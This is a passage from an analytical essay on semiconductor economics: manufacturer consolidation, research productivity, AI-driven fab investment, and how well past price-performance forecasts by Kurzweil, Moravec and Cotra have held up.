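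*Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan 2017) cites a VLSI Research count that fell from 29 companies in 2001 to eight in 2015. This count and the earlier one presumably differ in how recent a process has to be to qualify, but both fell. GlobalFoundries gave up developing the next process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Companies can absorb costs this way only until one of them has the whole market. Thompson and Spanuth projected that if the trend continued, then some time between 2026 and 2032 the leading edge would support only one manufacturer, and building one factory for each new process would take a whole year of the industry's revenue. They concluded that the trend had to break instead, and that manufacturers would have to introduce new processes much more slowly.

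So far the trend has broken mainly because revenue has grown. TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*). At that rate, a $30 billion factory costs less than two months of revenue. But new processes are arriving somewhat more slowly. TSMC took three years to get from 3nm to 2nm, and expects to take about as long to reach A14.

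It is less clear that having so few manufacturers is bad for progress. ICLE (2026) argues that high profits reward companies for taking extraordinary risks and pay for the next generation, so removing those profits would slow progress. The worked example partly supports this, because a manufacturer forced to sell at the lowest possible price has no money left to cover the cost of a delay.

But a company without rivals also has less reason to replace its own products, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. Suppose the manufacturer in the example already earns $5 billion a year from the same customers on its old process. The new one then adds only $7 billion a year, worth $26.5 billion over five years, and isn't worth building. If a rival would otherwise take those customers, the manufacturer would lose the old profits anyway, so the full $12 billion counts. Progress may therefore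 depend on Samsung and Intel staying close enough to TSMC to take its customers.

New competitors are unlikely to appear quickly, even if they have plenty of money. According to 张, TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's factory project, but its chief executive insists that TSMC would have to run the plant.

### Research takes more people

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied how much research it takes to sustain Moore's law. They divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. They then calculated

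research productivity = yearly growth in transistors per chip / effective number of researchers

The growth rate stayed at about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, while the number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to growth as before. To keep up the pace, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years.

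The measure understates what recent research has achieved because it counts only transistors. A company that spends its research budget on saving power, or on circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, appears to have achieved nothing. But density growth has slowed sharply since 2014, so research productivity by this measure has probably fallen even faster.

Needing more researchers doesn't by itself stop progress. An 18-fold increase in researchers over 43 years is about 7% a year, so research spending has to grow about 7% a year faster than researchers' pay. An industry can afford that for a long time if its sales grow quickly. But when sales grow 5% a year, as they did from 1996 to 2016, research takes up a growing share of revenue.

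The condition is much harder to meet for a technology that might replace silicon, because the profits are distant and uncertain. If a successor earned the same $12 billion a year as the process in the example, from a factory that also cost $30 billion, it would be worth $15.5 billion at launch, net of the factory's cost. If launch is 15 years away and the chance of success is 10%, the prospect is worth about $370 million today. That could fund a sizable laboratory, but it is a small fraction of what a new generation of silicon costs to develop.

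Companies can share long-range research, and Khan used archives and interviews to study how that has gone. By the 1990s the big chipmakers had cut back the central laboratories that once did this work, and relied more on joint organisations and universities. The Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which ran the industry's search for a new switch, had not found one when Khan finished his study, and the organisations around it were weakening. The industry's main research consortium had been losing paying members since the 1990s. SEMATECH, the industry's manufacturing consortium, stopped operating independently in 2015, after its largest members left.

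Khan traces this partly to the shrinking number of manufacturers. Few others want to pay for research on the newest processes when only a handful of companies can use it. Intel, Samsung and TSMC each invested directly in ASML to get extreme ultraviolet machines built, but that technology fitted the factories they already had. Private investors did not fill the gap either. Only 36 new chip companies received their first venture capital between 2007 and 2011, compared with 44 in 2003 alone. Start-ups have found money more easily since the AI boom began, so that part of his evidence is out of date.

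Governments bought or funded most of the earlier successors before they were profitable. Khan doubted that the US government would do so again on the same scale, because chipmakers everywhere faced the same obstacle and no rival country was ahead. The US defence research agency DARPA had cut its spending on replacements for silicon in the decade after 2005.

### Thompson and Spanuth's loop

For decades, better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories between 2008 and 2017. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle can reverse. If processors improve slowly, people replace them less often and some users move to specialised chips. Sales of ordinary processors then grow more slowly, which leaves less money to improve them.

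They model the choice between an ordinary processor and a more expensive specialised one. A buyer could spend the same money on the specialised chip, and keep it for T years, or on a series of improving ordinary ones. If P_s is the speed of the specialised chip, P_u the starting speed of the ordinary one, and r the rate at which ordinary ones improve, the specialised chip does more work when

P_s × T > ∫ P_u × e^(rt) dt, taken from 0 to T

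If T is five years, the specialised chip has to be 3.1 times as fast to be the better choice when ordinary processors improve by 48% a year, but only 1.2 times as fast when they improve by 8% a year. According to US price statistics, those were the rates of improvement per dollar in 2000–04 and 2008–13, respectively.

Specialised chips also need enough buyers to cover the cost of designing them. Thompson and Spanuth estimate how many a company has to make:

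| Speed compared with an ordinary processor | Chips needed at 48% improvement a year | Chips needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

There were signs that the loop had started. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Americans kept a smartphone for 23 months on average in 2014 and 31 months in 2018.

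The prediction about users has held up well. AI developers moved to specialised chips and got rapid improvement, while ordinary processors have improved slowly. But Thompson and Spanuth also expected specialisation to leave less money for leading-edge processes, because specialised chips would sell in smaller numbers, stay in use for longer and often be made on older processes. AI chips have instead brought in more money for the leading edge. TSMC makes them in the same factories as ordinary processors, so customers who switch from Intel to Nvidia still help to pay for the next process. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue.

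The two groups of users still don't benefit equally. TSMC designed A16 mainly for large AI chips, and AI demand has raised prices for everyone else. The company told investors in October that makers of consumer products and other price-sensitive goods were still struggling with higher component prices.

### AI as the new source of money

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% came from data centres. Xinhua reported net income of $65.3 billion in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Nvidia, a TSMC customer, thus made slightly more profit in three months than TSMC plans to spend on factories and equipment in the whole year.

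That budget is a record $60 to $64 billion. TSMC left it unchanged in October while raising its forecast of sales growth for 2026 to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, and analysts on average expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027. Bajarin expects chipmakers worldwide to buy $125 to $145 billion of manufacturing equipment this year.

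AI companies can pay so much because the silicon is a small part of what an AI chip costs. About 60 very large chips fit on a wafer. If half of them work and the wafer costs $30,000, the processed silicon in each working chip costs $1,000. Such a chip can sell for $26,000 or more. If the wafer price doubled and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, its customers would pay about 4% more. They would accept that for a modest power saving or speed gain.

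Bajarin thinks the cost per transistor is already rising. He estimates that the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip was about $5.40 at 5nm, stayed roughly flat until 3nm, and has climbed since. He expects it to reach around $11 at A16, with a range from the high single digits to the low teens. His model is proprietary, and he had to piece together much of the data. Reported wafer prices also suggest that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, but that their price has stayed about the same through 2nm. Those prices don't account for defects, which are a bigger problem for very large chips.

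He concludes that AI gave manufacturers a new reason to keep developing processes, rather than restoring the old economics of Moore's law. Without AI, he thinks, new processes would have slowed drastically or paused. This helps anyone who wants faster chips, but the effect on price-performance is mixed, because AI demand removes the pressure to make transistors cheaper. It also encourages manufacturers to add capacity for existing processes. TSMC's extra 3nm factories, for example, will increase supply without advancing the technology.

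### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less confident in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

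TSMC doesn't depend on the stock market for cash. In the third quarter it took in about twice as much from its operations as it spent on factories and equipment, and it holds about $126 billion in cash and securities. But a new factory could still turn out not to be worth building. If investors want a return of 15% instead of 10%, the earnings in the worked example are worth $40.2 billion, and the surplus almost disappears. The same happens if the factory sells 12% fewer wafers than planned.

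The second risk is more serious, because factories started now will earn their money from about 2028 to 2033. TSMC says it sends staff to check that American data centres are being built and have enough power. These checks can confirm that customers will be able to install the chips, but not that they will make money with them. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after employees' use of AI grew too expensive. It also reported that Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year in four months. These examples show strong demand for AI tools, but also a limit to what companies will pay for them.

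Nvidia reported its record quarter less than two weeks after the November fall in share prices, so the fall has not yet reduced sales. If sales do drop, the processes already close to production, A16 and probably A14, should still arrive, since most of the research is done. A lasting slump would more likely delay the generation after them, or reduce the number of companies that build it.

### Whether AI can make research cheaper

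AI might also lower the costs of moving to a new process. Nvidia's Dally described an early example in 2022. For each new process, the company has to redraw its library of basic circuits, which used to take around ten people most of a year. A program trained by trial and error drew 92% of the library in a few days on a couple of GPUs, and 12% of its circuits were smaller than the human designs.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests keep the best ones. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. It also made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut total training time by 1%, because the rest of the work took as long as before.

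AI has become much more capable since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best public models can, half the time, complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Much of chip design is similar work, with results a computer can check. But METR did not measure the cost of developing a manufacturing process, and there is no good measurement yet of how much AI has reduced that cost.

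Cheaper design would help small customers most, because they spread the design cost over far fewer chips. It would also reduce the number of buyers needed to justify a specialised chip, so some of the users Thompson and Spanuth expected to be left behind could get chips of their own.

Cheaper manufacturing research would change prices less. In the worked example, halving the $10 billion research bill lowers the break-even wafer price by 8%, and free research lowers it by 16%. TSMC's accounts suggest an even smaller effect. In the third quarter, it spent 7.8% of its revenue, or about $3.6 billion, on research, sales and administration combined, compared with $13.8 billion on factories and equipment. These figures understate what AI could save, because ASML and other suppliers also do a lot of research and include its cost in their machine prices.

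AI would be more valuable if it helped find better processes sooner. It would have to double researchers' productivity every ten years to cancel the trend that Bloom and colleagues measured, which now looks achievable for the work they do on computers. The rest requires experiments on real wafers, and a leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the factory. If a new process takes twelve successive rounds of experiments, the wafers alone take three years, even if AI analyses each result instantly. AI could reduce the number of rounds, for example from twelve to six, by predicting which experiments will fail, but its predictions would have to be right about materials and defects that nobody has measured yet.

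Building the factory also takes time. In October TSMC announced another 3nm factory in Tainan. Although TSMC has already run the 3nm process for years, it expects the factory to start volume production in the first half of 2028, more than a year after the announcement. Equipment is in short supply. TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have to spend 40% more in the fourth quarter than in the third to reach even the low end of its budget.

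## How far the past pattern supports a forecast

Several forecasts that extended the price-performance trend by twenty years or more can now be checked. Moravec's forecast for the 2020s was about right, at least if graphics chips count. Kurzweil's was several hundred times too high, and the gap is growing. Statistical methods can put a margin of error on such forecasts, but even the best-tested method would have failed to predict that transistor costs would start falling more slowly.

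### Scoring Kurzweil and Moravec

For 2025, Kurzweil's fitted formula gives

log10 S = 6 × 3.4^1.25 − 11 = 16.7

so $1,000 should have bought about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second. Epoch AI's average for late 2025 is 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Multiplying by 1,000 dollars and dividing by 16 bits gives about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second, nearly 600 times less than the forecast.

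Some of the gap comes from how the comparison is made. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and US prices have nearly doubled since 2000. If his $1,000 is in 2000 dollars, the shortfall shrinks to about 300-fold. He also tracked exceptional machines rather than the average purchase. With Google's TPU v6e, the best-value chip in Epoch AI's data, and 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, the shortfall is still about 60-fold. That figure still understates the shortfall, because it uses peak speed and Google's own costs and leaves out the rest of the computer.

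Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports that the figures in his own 2024 book are about one hundredth of that, and that the book makes no new quantified forecast.

His assumption that growth would accelerate explains only part of the error. For 2000, the formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second and a doubling time of 1.2 years. Even if the formula had kept growth at that rate, its forecast for 2025 would have been 27 times too high after inflation. The assumed acceleration multiplied the error by another 11. The formula now has price-performance growing by about 118% a year, while Epoch AI measures 49%, so the gap widens by almost half every year. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by about 2049. At 49% a year, it would buy about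 10^18.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated that matching a brain would take much less computing power. He compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that the retina's job takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so he put its requirement at 10^14 instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach this in the 2020s, and his graph showed how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

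| Forecast | Speed expected for $1,000 | Expected date | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s | 10^12 | 2020 or 2030 | Graphics cards passed it around 2010 |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10^14 | 2020s | About 9 × 10^13 in late 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 5 × 10^16 | 2025 | About 9 × 10^13 in late 2025 |

The first row comes from *Robot Predictions Evolution*, where Moravec recalls expecting a $10,000 computer to perform 10 trillion operations per second. He was about a decade too pessimistic. His later forecast looked slightly optimistic halfway through the forecast period. For that year, Grace (2015) read a price of about $1 per billion floating-point operations per second off Moravec's graph and estimated the actual price at $3.

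An instruction differs from an arithmetic operation, but AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* uses a conversion based on existing computers, which makes 10^14 instructions per second equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second. The best gaming cards in Our World in Data's series passed that level in 2022, at over 5 × 10^13 for $1,000. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 gigahertz, performs 3.2 × 10^11 instructions per second, about 1/300 of 10^14. Counting graphics chips seems fair, because Moravec based his estimate on computer vision, which they do well.

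Moravec and Kurzweil both expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the power required was 200 times higher than Moravec's, but he assumed a faster trend, which made up the difference. Moravec's forecast was also easier to meet because it named a whole decade, and at 49% a year, price-performance rises 54-fold in ten years.

Kurzweil also made many predictions about how people would use computers. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked nine volunteers to judge 172 statements he had made in 1999 about 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 and 127 out of 147. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites a later check that found only 24% of his predictions for 2019 accurate. But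 many of the developments he expected by 2009 had happened by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed, as he was with hardware.

### Few changes, chosen in hindsight

One accurate forecast doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. The replacement argument rests on about four changes of technology, of which only one clearly fits the pattern. If each successor had only an even chance of arriving in time, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four did. People are also more likely to notice and build a theory on an unbroken run of successes than on a run that stopped.

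In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Lanier (2001) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit his curves. Lanier said someone could plot Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a few failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was bound to wind down. He thought that would be a poor argument, but no worse than Kurzweil's. He also objected to treating five kinds of computing hardware as phases of a single process. He gave the example of dinosaurs, which probably grew faster than linearly while they were competing on size, until other kinds of competition replaced that one.

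In *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines makes the exponential trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that a calculator from 1901 could beat a computer from 2001. Lanier hadn't claimed that it could, and the fall in the cost of computing isn't in doubt. But the choice of machines affects how fast that cost seems to have fallen, as the gap between Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's figures for the years up to 1950 shows.

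In the same reply, which Edge published, Kurzweil argued that being bigger may or may not help an animal, whereas better price-performance is always an advantage. This explains why people keep trying to improve computers, but not why they would keep succeeding. Travellers would presumably like faster airliners too, but airliner speeds have hardly changed in 70 years.

Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, made a more technical objection. In an S-curve with a ceiling M, a quantity y grows at the rate

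k × (1 − y/M)

where k is the growth rate at the start. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than in a pure exponential. When y is 10% of the ceiling, growth is 10% slower, which is still hard to see in noisy data. By the time anyone can tell the two curves apart, only about tenfold growth may remain. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the growth Kurzweil expects to take off will soon level out.

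The replacement argument allows for each technology following an S-curve, so the objection works only if the next curve fails to start in time. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity extended*, agrees that S-curves often follow one another, but says that periods of slow growth separate them. The history of computing gives this claim limited support, since Nordhaus's post-war data show only one clear lull, though silicon may now be entering another.

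Modis has also tried to test Kurzweil's broader claim that all change is accelerating. He combined thirteen sources' lists of the most important events in the history of the universe, including his own list. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that his curve put the fastest change around 1990. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that exponential growth would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that he has seen none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033.

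This test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's graphs, because someone has to decide what counts as a milestone. Someone else compiling the list might have included the rise of neural networks in the 2010s. Milestones are also weak evidence about the price of computing, however they are counted.

### Armstrong's counterfactual test

Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing a trend that has no agreed explanation by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently. If ordinary accidents could easily have broken the trend, either it is not a law or it depends on conditions that nobody has stated.

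Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is hard to defend in its widest form, which covers biological evolution as well as technology. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed complex life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have stopped Europe from having one. Anyone who believes that the law fixes the pace of all these events would have to reject much of what biologists and historians think.

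Moore's law does much better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine a technological civilisation lasting through the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing. If Intel had gone bankrupt, another company would probably have taken its place. The law may need a free market, in which case the test has revealed a hidden assumption. They think Kurzweil's law also passes if limited to computing.

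The obvious objection to the test is that it is subjective. When Armstrong first presented it, he admitted that it felt informal, and a reader objected that he had gone easier on Moore's law than on its rivals. Harsher tests are easy to imagine. Silicon might have lacked a good natural insulator, as gallium arsenide does, or the Second World War and the Cold War might never have happened, which would have left electronic computers and integrated circuits with few early buyers.

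Armstrong and colleagues also say that Moore's law has survived changes of substrate, "from transistors to GPUs". But GPUs are made of transistors, so this example doesn't show that the trend can survive the end of silicon. Their verdict also looks weaker now than when they published it in 2014, because the growth of transistor density has since slowed sharply. Even a trend that is robust to accidents of history can run into physical and economic limits.

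### Technologies as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the smooth exponential with a random walk. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Forecasters who fit a straight trend line assume that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, a bad year permanently raises the path of costs, and later shocks add to it.

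Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true drift, and it grows with the square of the horizon because an error in the estimated yearly rate repeats every year.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at various dates in the past and forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels, plastics, beer and computer memory. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past yearly changes in cost. The average squared errors were about twice as large as the model predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next (θ = 0.63), the model matched the size of the errors well. More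 than about eleven years ahead, though, costs tended to fall more slowly than it predicted.

With this correction, the standard deviation of the error becomes

K × √(A / (1 + θ²))

A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

Their figures for transistors are a drift of −0.50, a K of 0.24 and 37 yearly changes. Suppose someone had used these in 2011 to forecast the cost of a transistor in 2020:

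- τ + τ²/m = 9 + 81/37 = 11.2
- A = −1.26 + 2.62 × 11.2 = 28.1
- Standard deviation = 0.24 × √(28.1/1.40) = 1.08

The logarithm of the transistor price is expected to fall by 9 × 0.50 = 4.5, so the central forecast is that transistors become e^4.5, or about 90, times cheaper. Going two standard deviations either way gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 770 times. The same calculation for DRAM gives a much wider interval because its price is more erratic.

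| | Central forecast | 95% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, 2011–20 | 90 times cheaper | 10 to 770 times | 1.9 times |
| DRAM, 2010–20 | 90 times cheaper | 2 to 3,500 times | 4 to 5 times |

The actual figure for transistors uses Khan and Mann's estimates for 28nm and 5nm. It lies about 3.6 standard deviations below the central forecast, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand under the model. Differences in how the two sources measure cost are unlikely to explain so large a miss. A more likely explanation is that the model uses a constant drift for each technology, but the drift of transistor costs changed when smaller transistors stopped being much cheaper to make. For DRAM, the interval did include the slowdown, but only because it was so wide that few outcomes would have fallen outside it.

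Farmer and Lafond argue that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But their sample may make the method look more reliable than it is, because they started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Nobody can know in advance whether a successor to silicon will improve clearly or resemble the technologies they dropped.

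Forecasting costs from production instead of time would probably not help much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when forecasts from Moore's law are badly wrong, those from Wright's law are usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The method can also give a rough interval for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a rate of 41% a year over 18 years, which is a drift of 0.34. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also less predictable, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.28. With these values, a dollar would buy 31 times as much 16-bit computing after ten years, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 600 times. That interval is equivalent to growth of between 5% and 90% a year. If the drift is about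 to change, as it did for transistors, even this interval is too narrow.

### Hardware prices in AI forecasts

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world by comparing the computation needed to train an AI capable of doing so with the amount developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10^24 operations. Her forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, so prices would have to keep falling at that rate until about 2078.

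Cotra's forecast for 2025 was close. An H100 can perform up to about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and it rented for around $1.70 an hour in October 2025. If a training program reached a third of that speed, as she assumed, a dollar bought about 7 × 10^17 operations, or 9 × 10^17 in 2020 dollars. By September 2026, higher rents had brought that down to about 5 × 10^17, slightly below her trend.

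Other forecasters expected prices to fall more slowly. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with answers from a forecasting tournament. The median answers of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments, imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years. Over 25 years, that would make computing about 70 times cheaper, compared with 1,000 times on Cotra's assumption.

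Cotra's overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander concluded that she had been fairly close on hardware prices and on how much companies would spend. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Altogether, the computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected.

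The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander replies that the end of Moore's law hardly matters if transformative AI arrives first. The growth rates support him in the short run. If falling hardware prices contribute a factor of 1.49 a year, the total would still grow about sevenfold a year without them. Nostalgebraist's point is stronger over several decades, because spending can't keep multiplying once it takes up a large share of the economy, and five years of accurate price forecasts are little evidence about the 2070s.

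*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that anyone who extends Moore's law for decades should also extend the rise in factory costs. If those costs double every four years, they grow about six times as fast as the world economy. Keeping factories' share of the economy constant would then require new generations to arrive six times more slowly, which would stretch a doubling time of 3.5 years to about twenty. But measured factory costs have risen by only 11% a year, which would stretch the doubling time to about twelve years. The argument also depends on all progress coming from new factories, and much of the recent gain in AI chips came from design.

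In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the slowdown in hardware to argue against the idea that AI systems able to improve themselves would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Moore's law is one of his main examples of rapid growth meeting physical and economic limits. He overstates how close transistors are to the size of atoms, probably because he mistakes a node label for a physical measurement. He also counts transistors per chip, but the price-performance of AI chips has kept growing quickly while growth in transistor density has slowed.

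Thorstad's most specific target is a formula from Bostrom's later work:

rate of change of intelligence = design effort / difficulty

Bostrom supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity under constant effort. If so, each added unit of capacity must have become easier to achieve, with difficulty falling as 1/I, where I is intelligence. Once AI systems do the design work, effort rises in proportion to I, so the growth rate is proportional to I² and I reaches infinity at a finite date.

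Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, because Bloom and colleagues found that chip research had increased 18-fold. This correction alone is too small to support his conclusion. At 35% a year for 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 400,000-fold. The number added each year rose by the same factor, so the effort per added transistor still fell about 22,000-fold. The correction changes Bostrom's growth rate from I² to roughly I^1.8, and at that rate I still reaches infinity at a finite date.

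Thorstad's case depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence rose by the same amount each year while research grew 18-fold, progress became 18 times harder. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds.
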